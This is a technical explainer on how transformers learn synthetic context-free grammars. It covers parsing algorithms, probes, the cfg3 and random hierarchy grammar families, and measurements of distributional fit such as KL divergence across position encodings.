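# How transformers learn synthetic context-free grammars and represent parse structure

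## Context-free grammars, parsing algorithms and transformers

A context-free grammar (CFG) is a set of rules for building strings. Each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of what surrounds the original symbol. Linguists use CFGs to describe how words group into phrases, and computer scientists use them to define programming languages. A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. In a series of experiments, researchers write an artificial grammar, generate a large body of text from it, train a transformer on the text, and then examine the inside of the network for signs of the grammar.

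For a string from an artificial grammar, standard algorithms can compute the exact parse and the exact probabilities. In English, the true probability of the next word is unknown, and linguists disagree about how to analyze many sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give this advantage of artificial text as their reason for working with grammars. They argue that explaining how a transformer performs a task requires a well-defined algorithm for the same task to compare with the network's internal states, and that no such algorithm is known for most of the impressive things language models do. The transformer receives only the strings, without the rules or the parses, so any match between its internal states and the grammar must come from training on the strings.

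### Grammars, trees and spans

*Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a CFG as a set of terminals, a set of nonterminals, a set of rules and a start symbol. Terminals are the symbols that appear in the finished string, such as the words of a sentence. Nonterminals stand for kinds of phrase and do not appear in the finished string. Each rule has a single nonterminal to the left of its arrow and a sequence of symbols to the right. For example, the rule NP → Det Nominal makes a noun phrase out of a determiner and a nominal, and further rules turn those two into "a" and "flight". Generation begins with the start symbol and replaces nonterminals until only terminals remain.

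A parse tree records which rules produced which parts of the string. Each node covers a span, which is a contiguous stretch of the string, so one can also write the tree as a list of labelled spans. In *The Inside-Outside Algorithm*, Collins does this for "the woman saw him": the sentence symbol S covers words 1 to 4, a noun phrase covers 1 to 2, a verb phrase covers 3 to 4, and each single word has its part of speech. The formulas below follow his convention, in which positions count from 1 and a span includes both ends.

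A grammar is recursive if a nonterminal can expand into a string that contains the same nonterminal. Jurafsky and Martin's miniature English grammar contains the rule Nominal → Nominal Noun, which can be applied repeatedly to build "morning flight" and longer compounds without limit. Recursion allows a finite set of rules to generate infinitely many strings.

The parsing algorithms in this section require a grammar in Chomsky normal form, where each rule rewrites a nonterminal as either exactly two nonterminals or exactly one terminal. Any CFG that does not generate the empty string can be converted to this form. For example, the rule A → B C D becomes A → B X and X → C D, where X is a new symbol. The conversion preserves the strings but changes their parse trees, so recovering the original trees requires removing the extra symbols afterwards.

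A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) assigns a probability to every rule, and the probabilities of all the rules that expand a given nonterminal add up to 1. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules used in it, and the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its trees. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Statistical Constituency Parsing* with the sentence "Book the dinner flight". Under their made-up rule probabilities, the sensible tree, which means booking a flight that serves dinner, has probability 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, while a second tree, which means booking a flight on behalf of the dinner, has probability 6.1 × 10⁻⁷.

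Multiplying rule probabilities in this way assumes that the choice of rule for a nonterminal does not depend on the rest of the tree. English violates this assumption. Jurafsky and Martin cite counts from Switchboard, a corpus of American telephone conversations, in which 91% of subject noun phrases are pronouns but only 34% of object noun phrases are. A PCFG with a single noun-phrase symbol cannot express that difference. Text sampled from a PCFG satisfies the assumption by construction, which is partly why it is tractable and why it differs from English.

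The following PCFG has one nonterminal, S, and one terminal, a:

S → S S, with probability 0.4

S → a, with probability 0.6

This grammar generates strings of one or more a's, three on average. If its probabilities were swapped, a third of all derivations would grow forever, and the finished strings would have a total probability of only two thirds. A PCFG also determines the probability of the next token given everything before it. This is the total probability of all strings that begin with the prefix and the new token, divided by the total probability of all strings that begin with the prefix. In this grammar, a string ends after its first a with probability 0.6. If it continues, it ends after the second with probability 0.36, and if it continues again, it ends after the third with probability 0.27. A language model that had learned the grammar perfectly would output these probabilities,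 which would require tracking how many a's had appeared.

### Why parsers count spans and not trees

The string "aaa" has two parse trees under this grammar, since either the first two a's or the last two can form a unit. Each tree uses the first rule twice and the second rule three times, so each has probability 0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.03456. A string of four a's has five trees, and a string of five has fourteen. These counts are the Catalan numbers, which grow by a factor approaching four with each additional token.

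Ordinary English can be just as ambiguous. In *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (1982), Church and Patil ran the EQSP parser on sentences of the form "It was the number of products of products of products". The number of parses matched the Catalan numbers exactly, reaching 4,862 trees for a sentence with nine prepositional phrases.

The number of spans grows far more slowly. A string of n tokens has n(n+1)/2 spans, and there are (n³ − n)/6 ways in total to divide them into a left and a right part. The figures for strings of a's under the toy grammar compare as follows.

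| Tokens | Parse trees | Spans | Ways to split a span in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 4,862 | 55 | 165 |
| 20 | 1,767,263,190 | 210 | 1,330 |

A parser can work with spans because the grammar is context-free. Whether tokens 4 to 9 can form a noun phrase depends only on those tokens, so the parser can compute the result once, store it in a table, and reuse it for every larger phrase that might contain that span. Building solutions to larger problems from stored solutions to smaller ones is called dynamic programming.

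The standard dynamic program for parsing is the CKY algorithm, which bears the initials of Cocke, Kasami and Younger. It computes, for every span from i to j, the set T(i, j) of nonterminals that can produce that span. Writing xᵢ for the token at position i:

T(i, i) = every A with a rule A → xᵢ

T(i, j) = every A with a rule A → B C such that, for some k with i ≤ k < j, B is in T(i, k) and C is in T(k+1, j)

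The second line checks, for every possible split point k in the span, whether some rule joins a nonterminal on the left with one on the right. The string belongs to the language if the start symbol is in T(1, n). To recover trees as well, the program stores with each entry a pointer to the pair of smaller entries that produced it. The finished table then contains all the parses compactly.

The program can process spans in any order, as long as it finishes the parts of a span before the span itself. The version in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook reads the string from left to right and, at each new token, fills in all the spans that end there, shortest first. That order suits a comparison with language models, most of which also process text from left to right. The total work grows in proportion to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length.

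### Inside and outside probabilities

CKY determines which nonterminals are possible over a span. The inside-outside algorithm determines how probable they are. It makes two passes, and the first is CKY with sums and products in place of yes and no. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that nonterminal A, once it appears, produces exactly the tokens from i to j:

α(A, i, i) = P(A → xᵢ)

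α(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k+1, j), summed over all rules A → B C and all k from i to j − 1

The value α(S, 1, n) is the probability of the whole string. For "aaa", each token has an inside value of 0.6, and each two-token span has 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. The full string can split after the first or second token, so its probability is 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.144 + 0.144 × 0.6) = 0.06912. This equals the sum of the probabilities of the two trees, 0.03456 each, but the algorithm computes it without listing them.

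The second pass computes the outside probability β(A, i, j), the total probability of everything around the span. It covers all the ways in which the start symbol can produce the tokens before i, then an A, then the tokens after j. The pass starts from the whole string and works down to smaller spans:

β(S, 1, n) = 1, and β(A, 1, n) = 0 for every other A

β(A, i, j) = Σ P(B → C A) · α(C, k, i−1) · β(B, k, j) + Σ P(B → A C) · α(C, j+1, k) · β(B, i, k)

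A nonterminal A that does not span the whole string is the left or right child of some parent B. The first sum covers the cases where A is the right child and its sibling C spans tokens k to i − 1. The second covers the cases where A is the left child and its sibling spans tokens j + 1 to k. Each term is the product of the rule's probability, the sibling's inside probability and the parent's outside probability.

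The product α(A, i, j) × β(A, i, j) is the total probability of all trees that have an A over that span. Collins justifies the step by cutting any such tree in two at the A. Every way of filling the inside combines with every way of filling the outside, so the sum over combinations factors into the product of two sums. Dividing by the probability of the string gives a posterior, the probability that the span really is an A given the tokens on the page. (Some authors leave out the division and call the bare product the marginal probability.)

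For "aaa" the values come to:

| Span | Inside | Outside | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single token | 0.6 | 0.1152 | 1 |
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 0.144 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Tokens 2 and 3 | 0.144 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Tokens 1 to 3 | 0.06912 | 1 | 1 |

The span over tokens 1 and 2 has a posterior of one half because it occurs in one of two equally probable trees. The string is already complete, so no further evidence could resolve the ambiguity.

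According to Jurafsky and Martin, Baker proposed the inside-outside algorithm in 1979, and it is usually used to estimate unknown rule probabilities from unparsed sentences. In experiments with artificial grammars, the rule probabilities are already known, and the inside, outside and posterior values serve as reference values that experimenters can look for in a network.

### Local and global ambiguity

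"aaa" is globally ambiguous, which means that the whole string has more than one parse tree. Ambiguity can also be local: a stretch of the string fits several rules, although the string as a whole may allow only one parse. A second toy grammar has local ambiguity and no global ambiguity at all:

R → P Q

P → a b, or P → a b c, each with probability 0.5

Q → c a, or Q → a b, each with probability 0.5

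The grammar generates the four strings "abca", "abab", "abcca" and "abcab", each with probability 0.25 and exactly one parse. Even so, only three of the eight entries for R, P and Q in a CKY-style table for "abcab" belong to its parse. The first two tokens could be a P or a Q, and so could the last two. Tokens 3 and 4 could be a Q, which combines with a P over tokens 1 and 2 to form an R that leaves out the final b.

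Someone reading the string from left to right has the same problem. After "abca", either the string ends, in which case P was "ab" and Q was "ca", or a "b" follows, in which case P was "abc" and the last "a" begins a Q. Each has probability 0.5, and the parent of the "c" stays undecided until the next step. The best possible prediction is an even split between "b" and the end of the string, and a reader has to carry both analyses forward to produce it.

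A parser can easily keep track of two analyses when there is only one level of phrases. If P and Q could combine into larger units that were just as hard to tell apart, the candidates at each level would multiply those at the next, and a table of spans would again be the sensible way to keep track of them. Allen-Zhu and Li observe that bracket matching avoids this problem, because an adjacent pair "()" must belong together and a parser can match it immediately. They wanted grammars that cannot be parsed so greedily, so they designed their own.

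The second toy grammar is a small example of the type they mostly use, the layered grammar. Its symbols belong to separate levels, and each rule rewrites a symbol of one level into symbols of the next. Allen-Zhu and Li's rules produce two or three symbols each. All the trees have the same depth, and recursion is impossible because no symbol can contain another of its own level. Every token also descends from exactly one nonterminal at each level, called its ancestor. In "abcab" the ancestors at the middle level are P, P, P, Q and Q. A nonterminal boundary is a token where a nonterminal's subtree ends, so the boundaries at the middle level of this string are tokens 3 and 5. An experimenter can therefore correctly label every token at every level. The recursive grammar S → S S does not permit this, because the number of nodes above a token varies from tree to tree.

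### What a transformer computes

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. The first layer's input at each position contains information about that token alone, and later hidden states also contain information from elsewhere in the string.

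Attention moves this information. For the token at position i, an attention head computes a weight for each position j by comparing a vector derived from the hidden state at i with one derived from the hidden state at j. In the standard form, these attention weights are positive and add up to 1. The head uses them to take a weighted average of the linearly transformed hidden states, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state at position i. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The small version of GPT-2 and the standard version of BERT, which recur in this research, both have 12 layers with 12 heads each and hidden states of 768 numbers.

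The inside recursion combines results about adjacent spans, which may be stored many tokens apart. In a transformer, only attention can bring these results together, so researchers looking for parsing algorithms study attention weights closely. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi et al., 2023) proves that a transformer with suitable weights can execute both the inside and outside recursions on strings up to a fixed length, though training may not find such weights.

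The attention computation described above does not use the order of the tokens, so a transformer needs position encodings. An absolute encoding adds a vector for each position to the token vectors at the start. A relative encoding changes the attention weights according to the distance between two tokens. Rotary encoding rotates the two vectors that a head compares by angles proportional to their positions, so the result of the comparison depends on the distance between the two tokens. The choice of encoding matters for grammars because the same phrase can begin at many different positions.

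Transformers are commonly trained on text in two ways. A causal model, such as GPT, predicts each token from the tokens before it, and its attention weights for later positions are zero. A masked model, such as BERT, receives the string with some tokens hidden and predicts those from the context on both sides. Both kinds of training adjust the network to give the correct token a higher probability, and no model can do better on average than the exact conditional probabilities of the grammar. The two tasks involve different amounts of uncertainty. A causal model that has processed "abca" is left with the even split described above, whereas a masked model's input includes the end of the string, so the c in "abca" can only belong to Q.

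### Probes

Researchers test whether hidden states contain parse structure by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a hidden state, such as the token's ancestor at a given level. A linear probe computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, then picks the label with the highest score. Researchers fit the probe's weights on strings with known parses, keeping the transformer's weights fixed, and measure the probe's accuracy on new strings.

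Restricting the probe to weighted sums is meant to keep it from doing the parsing itself. A hidden state that merely stored the tokens "abcab" would contain enough information to recover the parse, and a large enough classifier could learn to compute the parse from them. Zhao and colleagues say that a probe should detect only the information in question, so it should do badly on token vectors before they pass through the network and well on them afterward.

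A linear probe can be accurate even if the model has not parsed the string. In the second toy grammar, the parent of the third token is Q in both strings of length four and P in both strings of length five. A probe on the final token's hidden state could therefore name that parent without error using only the final token's position, which an absolute position encoding supplies even before training. Probes of models trained on English have a related problem, because meaning often reveals the structure. Zhao and colleagues cite Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), who found that probes recovered syntax much less well from sentences that were grammatical but meaningless. Strings from an artificial grammar have no meaning for a probe to use, but experimenters still have to control for simpler cues such as length and position.

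Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the hidden states contain the information. The network might compute a token's ancestor as a by-product and never use it to predict the next token. To show that the network uses this information, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by altering the hidden state so that the probe's output changes to a different ancestor, and then check whether the network's predictions change as the grammar requires.

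## The synthetic grammars and what makes them hard

The choice of grammar limits what an experiment with artificial text can show. With any artificial grammar, the experimenter knows the parses and next-token probabilities, and the strings have no meaning that could hint at their structure. The experimenter also controls how hard the grammar is and how much text the model receives. Allen-Zhu and Li generated new strings throughout training, about 4.9 billion tokens for each model, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

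Allen-Zhu and Li wanted grammars with strong local ambiguity and long-range dependencies, in which a token depends on another one hundreds of positions earlier. They judged English grammars too easy on both counts. Programming languages and matched brackets have too little local ambiguity.

### The cfg3 family

The main grammars, the cfg3 family, have seven levels: a root symbol, five levels of nonterminals, and the terminals. In the five hard versions, every level below the root has three symbols. All of a symbol's rules are equally likely. Since each rule produces two or three symbols, six rounds of rewriting turn the root into a string of 2⁶ = 64 to 3⁶ = 729 tokens. The versions differ in how many rules each symbol has, and the table lists them from easiest to hardest.

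| Grammar | Rules per symbol | Median length | 95th percentile of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 2, never with the same symbol twice in a row | 278 | 342 |
| cfg3i | 2 | 307 | 386 |
| cfg3h | 2 or 3 | 238 | 300 |
| cfg3g | 3 | 258 | 341 |
| cfg3f | 3 or 4 | 247 | 364 |

The median cfg3f string is shorter than the median cfg3b string, so length does not account for the ranking. Additional rules make the strings less predictable. Allen-Zhu and Li put the entropy of a cfg3b string at 169 bits and of a cfg3f string at 268 bits, the latter equivalent to choosing among 2²⁶⁸ equally likely strings. Even so, a random sequence of 300 tokens is almost certainly ungrammatical, because there are more than 10¹⁴⁰ such sequences and the language has somewhere above 10⁸⁰ strings.

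The hardest version, cfg3f, is about as much as the small GPT-2 can learn, and Allen-Zhu and Li stopped there because deeper grammars would have needed larger networks and longer training. A December 2025 paper in their series adds one more level in a grammar called cfg3k. Its strings are twice as long, so parsing them takes eight times as much computation, which grows with the cube of the length.

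### Why fewer symbols make parsing harder

Grammars with fewer symbols tend to be harder to parse. Three symbols can form only 9 different pairs and 27 different triples. The bottom-level rules of cfg3f use 4 of those pairs and 6 of those triples, so unrelated tokens often look like a phrase.

The ambiguity continues further up the tree. Allen-Zhu and Li name their symbols by number, with 1, 2 and 3 as the terminals, and cfg3f includes these rules:

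9 → 3 3

7 → 3 2

11 → 9 7, or 11 → 9 7 7

12 → 7 9 7

Suppose that the ten tokens 3332323332 make up a series of complete phrases. At the lowest level there is only one way to divide them, as 33, 32, 32, 33 and 32, which gives the symbols 9 7 7 9 7. At the next level there are two:

(9 7) (7 9 7), which gives 11 12

(9 7 7) (9 7), which gives 11 11

Nothing in the ten tokens favors either reading. Another rule makes 11 12 into a 13, and a further rule makes 11 11 part of a 15 if a 10 comes just before it. A parser therefore has to consult the neighboring tokens, which may be just as ambiguous. The whole string nearly always resolves the ambiguity.

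Two easier members of the family, cfg3e1 and cfg3e2, also have seven levels but far more symbols. From the root down, cfg3e1 has 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 27 and 9 symbols, and cfg3e2 has 1, 3, 9, 27, 27, 9 and 4. In the middle of cfg3e1, 27 symbols expand into sequences drawn from 81. Even if each of the 27 had four rules, all of length two, the rules would use less than 2% of the 6,561 possible pairs. A pair that matches a rule is therefore very likely to be a real phrase, so a parser can accept it immediately.

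Allen-Zhu and Li report that transformers learn both of these grammars very easily. Yet the strings of cfg3e2 have an entropy of 256 bits, almost as high as those of cfg3f. Unpredictability alone, then, does not make a grammar hard to learn, and the difference in local ambiguity is the more likely explanation. (Two passages in their paper state the relation backwards, as if fewer symbols made a grammar easier. Their results and their main discussion agree that fewer symbols make it harder.)

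A grammar can have too many rules for its number of terminals. In another family, cfg8, Allen-Zhu and Li also allowed rules that rewrite a symbol as a single symbol. With three or more rules per symbol and only three terminals, a random string would have been only a few edits from a grammatical one, so they added a fourth terminal. One-symbol rules also made many strings globally ambiguous. A token in such a string may have several possible ancestors at the same level, so a probe has no single correct answer to predict. For their probing experiments, they therefore built another family, cfg9, in which only one symbol per level may have a one-symbol rule. They sampled strings from each candidate grammar and rejected the grammar if the parses were not unique.

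### English grammars from the Penn Treebank

The Penn Treebank is a collection of English sentences that linguists have parsed by hand. Counting how often each rule occurs in its trees gives a PCFG for English. Allen-Zhu and Li built one and dropped every rule that occurred fewer than 50 times, which left 156 rules and 44 symbols. Its terminals are parts of speech, such as "plural noun", so the model never receives words.

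Strings from this grammar average 28 tokens and have an entropy of about 60 bits. Neighboring symbols often reveal their parent. For example, an adverb followed by an adjective must belong to an adjective phrase. A GPT-2 with two layers and 135,000 parameters learned to produce grammatical strings about 95% of the time. The small GPT-2 used for cfg3 has 86 million parameters, and much smaller models could not learn cfg3f at all.

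This finding concerns a simplified English. Real grammars have many rare rules, and Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that such rules require larger networks and longer training. They also argue that putting words back would not make the grammar harder, based on experiments in which each terminal of cfg3i stood for a bag of interchangeable tokens. The models learned which tokens belonged together and stored this in the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. The vocabularies had 90 or 300 tokens, far fewer than English has words.

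Zhao and colleagues took a much larger grammar from the same treebank, with 1,600 nonterminals and an average sentence length of about 25, and used it to generate text for masked language models. The sentences contain English words, but each word depends only on the nonterminal directly above it, so a verb and its object may make no sense together.

Such sentences can be hard to parse, even though their statistics may be easy to learn. Zhao and colleagues ran the inside-outside algorithm on text from their grammar, using the exact rule probabilities, and compared its best trees with those that had generated the text. It reached a per-sentence F1 of about 82%, a measure that combines the share of predicted spans that are correct with the share of correct spans found. Many sentences have several plausible trees, so even a perfect parser cannot always tell which one the generator used. A probe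 on a model trained with this grammar should therefore not be expected to reach 100%.

### Random hierarchy models

Allen-Zhu and Li designed cfg3 to be difficult, while a group of physicists has designed grammars simple enough to analyze mathematically. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) study the random hierarchy model, in which every symbol expands into exactly s symbols and every tree has L rounds of rules. All strings therefore have sᴸ tokens and the same tree shape. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely rules. The rules are chosen at random, except that no two symbols may share a right-hand side.

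Because the rules are random, the researchers can derive formulas for many statistics by averaging over all possible grammars. One formula gives the typical correlation between two tokens, which shrinks by a factor of about m for each level between the tokens and their nearest common ancestor. Distant tokens therefore provide weak but calculable evidence about the upper levels of the tree.

The quantity f measures how densely the rules fill the available space. A level has mv rules, and there are vˢ possible sequences of s symbols, so

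f = mv / vˢ = m / vˢ⁻¹

When f is small, few sequences are grammatical and the grammar produces strong statistical patterns. At f = 1, every sequence is grammatical and equally likely, so context doesn't help predict a token. Whatever the value of f, a learner has to discover the rules but never has to work out where a phrase ends, because the first s tokens always share a parent, as do the next s. Cagnetta and colleagues train their networks to predict only the last token of each string, given all the others.

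Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, removed the fixed tree shape. In their varying-tree version, each symbol has m₂ rules that produce pairs and m₃ rules that produce triples, so strings range from 2ᴸ to 3ᴸ tokens. The densities are f₂ = m₂/v for pairs and f₃ = m₃/v² for triples. They set both to the same value, f, in their experiments.

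When phrases vary in length, f also sets the amount of local ambiguity. If a rule has produced the triple a b c, some other rule produces the pair a b with probability f, in which case a parser has to consider both. Neighboring symbols with different parents also match some rule with probability about f, so a CKY-style table fills with false candidates as f rises. By the same measure, the bottom level of cfg3f has a density of 0.44 for pairs and 0.22 for triples.

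At high values of f, false candidates start to form complete trees. Parley and colleagues call a string globally ambiguous only if its trees have different symbols at the root, which is stricter than the usual definition. They tested networks with f = 1/v, where there is little ambiguity of any kind; with f = 1/4, where the ambiguity is local; and with f = 0.6 and 0.8, where it is also global.

Parley and colleagues use labeled examples to train the network to identify the root symbol of a complete string, rather than training it as a language model. They argue, based on an earlier result about fixed trees, that a network can learn this task from a feasible number of examples only by reconstructing the tree. Their main tests use much shorter strings than cfg3, with two or three rounds of rules and therefore at most 27 tokens. The theory assumes that v is very large, whereas the hard cfg3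 grammars have v = 3, so its predictions may not hold for them.

### Finite languages and recursive grammars

The cfg3 grammars and both random hierarchy models are layered, so they generate finite languages. No string of cfg3f is longer than 729 tokens. In principle, a program could recognize cfg3f by looking strings up in a list, without being able to handle nesting of arbitrary depth. In practice, no model could memorize that list. The 4.9 billion training tokens make up roughly 20 million strings, a negligible fraction of the language, so a successful model must have learned something general about the grammar. But success on a hierarchy of six rounds of rules does not show that transformers can learn context-free languages with unlimited nesting.

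The wording of some papers obscures this limit. Allen-Zhu and Li describe their grammars as recursive, although no symbol in them can contain itself. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) cites their results as evidence about "recursive grammatical structures", even though its theory assumes bounded depth. The limit also applies to later work that borrows the design. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) reports on models trained on 20 million strings from cfg3f, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar layered grammar with 64 terminals.

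A layered grammar also gives researchers no way to test a trained model on deeper strings. Another level requires new symbols and new rules, which the model has never encountered. With a recursive grammar, the same rules produce strings of any depth. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, wrote several grammars of this kind by hand, and the simplest generates nested parentheses:

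L0 → ( L1 ), with probability 0.7, or L0 → L0 L0, with probability 0.3

L1 → ( L1 ), with probability 0.8, or L1 → a, with probability 0.2

A string is a row of groups such as "(((a)))". The average group has five pairs of parentheses, and about one group in 87 has more than twenty. Depth has no upper limit, but deep groups are rare in the training text, so experimenters can test a model on grammatical strings with a depth of nesting it has almost never seen.

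The other grammars from Schulz and colleagues cover arithmetic expressions, simple English sentences and a reduced form of Python. Many of them include special tokens that mark where a phrase begins and ends, which removes most of the local ambiguity that makes cfg3 hard. Schulz and colleagues describe all of their grammars as unambiguous, but the rule L0 → L0 L0 gives "(a)(a)(a)" two parse trees, just as S → S S does for "aaa". Their models are tiny, with one to four layers, hidden states of 6 to 32 numbers and a window of 256 tokens. The results therefore concern recursion in small networks rather than ambiguity in larger ones, which the cfg3 results address.

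The table below compares the families, with depth counted in rounds of rules from the root to the tokens.

| Family | Depth | Recursion | Ambiguity | String length | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b to cfg3f | 6 | No | Strong local, almost no global | 64 to 729 tokens | Next token; masked tokens for comparison |
| cfg3e1, cfg3e2 | 6 | No | Weak local | 64 to 729 tokens | Next token |
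| cfg8 | At most 6 | No | Local and global | At most 729 tokens | Next token |
| English PCFG over parts of speech | Varies | Yes | Weak local | Average 28 tokens | Next token |
| English PCFG over words | Varies | Yes | Local and global | Average about 25 tokens | Masked tokens |
| Random hierarchy model, fixed tree | L | No | None | Exactly sᴸ tokens | Last token |
| Random hierarchy model, varying tree | L | No | Local, rising with f; global at high f | 2ᴸ to 3ᴸ tokens | Root symbol |
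| Nested parentheses | Unlimited | Yes | Only in how groups combine | No limit; window of 256 tokens | Next token |

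## Measuring whether a model has learned the grammar's distribution

A PCFG assigns a probability to every string. A causal language model does too, since multiplying its next-token probabilities gives the probability of the whole string. A model has learned the grammar in the fullest sense when the two sets of probabilities agree. A language with 10⁸⁰ strings is too large to check string by string, so researchers use summary measures, and a model can do well on some of them while having learned little of the grammar.

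### Valid strings and varied strings

The simplest measure is the share of a model's outputs that are grammatical. Allen-Zhu and Li had each model either write a whole string or complete a new string from its first 50 tokens, and checked the result with a dynamic program. The test is strict, because one wrong token among 250 usually makes the whole string ungrammatical. Memorization also helps little, because a 50-token opening from a cfg3 grammar has almost certainly never occurred in the training text.

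A model can pass this test and still have the wrong probabilities. The layered toy grammar from the first section generates "abca", "abab", "abcca" and "abcab", each with probability 0.25. A model that gives one of these strings probability 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each generates only grammatical strings, and so does a model that generates "abca" every time.

Experimenters therefore also measure variety. One method looks for repeated strings in a sample and relies on the birthday paradox: 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday, because they form 253 pairs. A sample of M strings contains about M²/2 pairs, so if a model sampled uniformly from N strings, the expected number of repeats would be about M²/(2N). With 20,000 samples and 40 million possible strings, that would be five repeats, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. Unequal probabilities make repeats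 more likely. A sample of 20,000 without a repeat therefore suggests that the model can produce on the order of M², or 4 × 10⁸, different strings.

Allen-Zhu and Li parsed 20,000 grammatical strings from each model and looked for repeats among the sequences of nonterminals higher up in the trees, because a model could produce many different strings by reusing a few trees and varying only the bottom level. For cfg3f, they estimated that the model generates at least about 4 × 10⁸ different sequences four rounds of rules below the root. This exceeds the model's 86 million parameters, and they conclude that the model does not depend on a small set of memorized patterns. The sample size determines this lower bound, which is tiny compared with the size of the language.

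Entropy gives a better idea of the total variety. To estimate it, one samples strings from the model and averages −log₂ of the probabilities the model assigns to them. The true value for cfg3f is 268 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's model with absolute position encoding had an estimated entropy of 275 bits, and their four other models had between 269 and 272. In the toy example, the lopsided model has an entropy of 1.36 bits where the grammar has 2, so measuring entropy reveals a fault that measuring validity does not. But entropy measures only how widely a model spreads its probability, so a model that generated four ungrammatical strings with equal probability would also have an entropy of 2 bits.

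### Divergence from the true probabilities

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions directly. For a grammar with string probabilities P and a model with string probabilities Q, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)], summed over all strings x

The KL divergence is zero only if the model matches the grammar's distribution exactly. For the lopsided model, the favored string contributes 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.7) = −0.37 bits, and the other three together contribute 0.75 × log₂(0.25/0.1) = 0.99 bits. The total is 0.62 bits, even though the model never produces an ungrammatical string.

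A low divergence implies that most of the model's output is grammatical. If a model gives a total probability of ε to ungrammatical strings, its divergence is at least −log(1 − ε), because only 1 − ε is left for the strings the grammar can produce.

For long strings, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated the divergence token by token. They drew a set S of 20,000 strings from the grammar, and at every position they compared the grammar's exact next-token probabilities, P*, with the model's, P:

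KL ≈ (1/|S|) Σₓ [1/(len(x) + 1)] Σᵢ Σₜ P*(t | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · log [P*(t | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) / P(t | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)]

Here x runs over the strings in S, i over the positions, and t over the terminals and the end of the string. The extra 1 in the length accounts for predicting the end of the string.

### Results by position encoding

Allen-Zhu and Li trained five models of roughly the size of the small GPT-2. Three differ in the position encodings described earlier: absolute, relative and rotary. In the other two, the attention weights do not depend on the tokens. One learns a fixed weight for each distance. The other has no learned attention weights, and each of its eight heads averages over a different number of recent tokens (1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255).

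Training took 100,000 steps, each on 96 windows of 512 tokens, for a total of 4.9 billion tokens. The windows were cut at random places from a continuous stream of strings. The per-token divergences were as follows:

| Grammar | Absolute | Relative | Rotary | Learned weight per distance | Uniform averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 0.00008 | 0.00011 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| cfg3i | 0.00024 | 0.00014 | 0.00028 | 0.00015 | 0.00021 |
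| cfg3h | 0.00078 | 0.00023 | 0.00023 | 0.00027 | 0.00036 |
| cfg3g | 0.00450 | 0.00034 | 0.00047 | 0.00058 | 0.00069 |
| cfg3f | 0.00455 | 0.00043 | 0.00060 | 0.00093 | 0.00112 |
| cfg3e1 | 0.00019 | 0.00014 | 0.00016 | 0.00013 | 0.00011 |
| cfg3e2 | 0.00031 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |

On the easy grammars, the choice of positional encoding hardly matters, and uniform averaging does as well as the alternatives. On cfg3f, absolute encoding does about ten times worse than relative encoding and four times worse than uniform averaging. The random cutting is a likely reason, because it lets a string start anywhere in a window. A token's absolute position then carries almost no information about its place in the string, and the model has to learn the same phrase separately at many positions.

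These small per-token divergences add up over a string. A typical cfg3f string has about 250 tokens, so the divergence over whole strings is roughly 1.1 for the absolute model and 0.11 for the relative one. Assuming natural logarithms (the formula does not specify the base), a divergence of 0.11 means that at least about 90% of the relative model's strings are grammatical. The same bound guarantees only about a third for the absolute model. Allen-Zhu and Li say that the absolute model did not learn cfg3g and cfg3f well.

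String length also makes per-token figures hard to compare between grammars. On the Penn Treebank grammar, a model with 1.3 million parameters had a divergence on the order of 0.001, about the same as uniform averaging on cfg3f, and wrote grammatical strings 99% of the time. Its strings are much shorter, so there are fewer chances to go wrong. (A larger vocabulary may also raise the figure, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out.)

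They ran each setting once and give no confidence intervals. The gap between absolute encoding and the rest is large and appears in both of the hardest grammars, so it is probably not due to chance. The gap between relative and rotary encoding is much smaller and could easily vary from run to run.

The absolute model also did worse than the relative and rotary models in the hardest of the experiments that replaced the terminals of cfg3i with bags of tokens. This version had a vocabulary of 90, and some tokens belonged to more than one bag. When every token in a bag was equally likely, the absolute model wrote grammatical strings 73% of the time, compared with 98% for relative encoding and 96% for rotary. When the probabilities were unequal, the absolute model scored 75%, relative 93% and rotary 85%. All five models exceeded 98% when the bags did not overlap.

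### Newer architectures

In Part 4.1 of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu returns to layered grammars as one of five synthetic tasks for comparing architectures. The paper compares transformers with three "linear" models, GLA, Mamba2 and GDN. These replace attention over all earlier tokens with a running summary of fixed size, so they need less computation to process long inputs.

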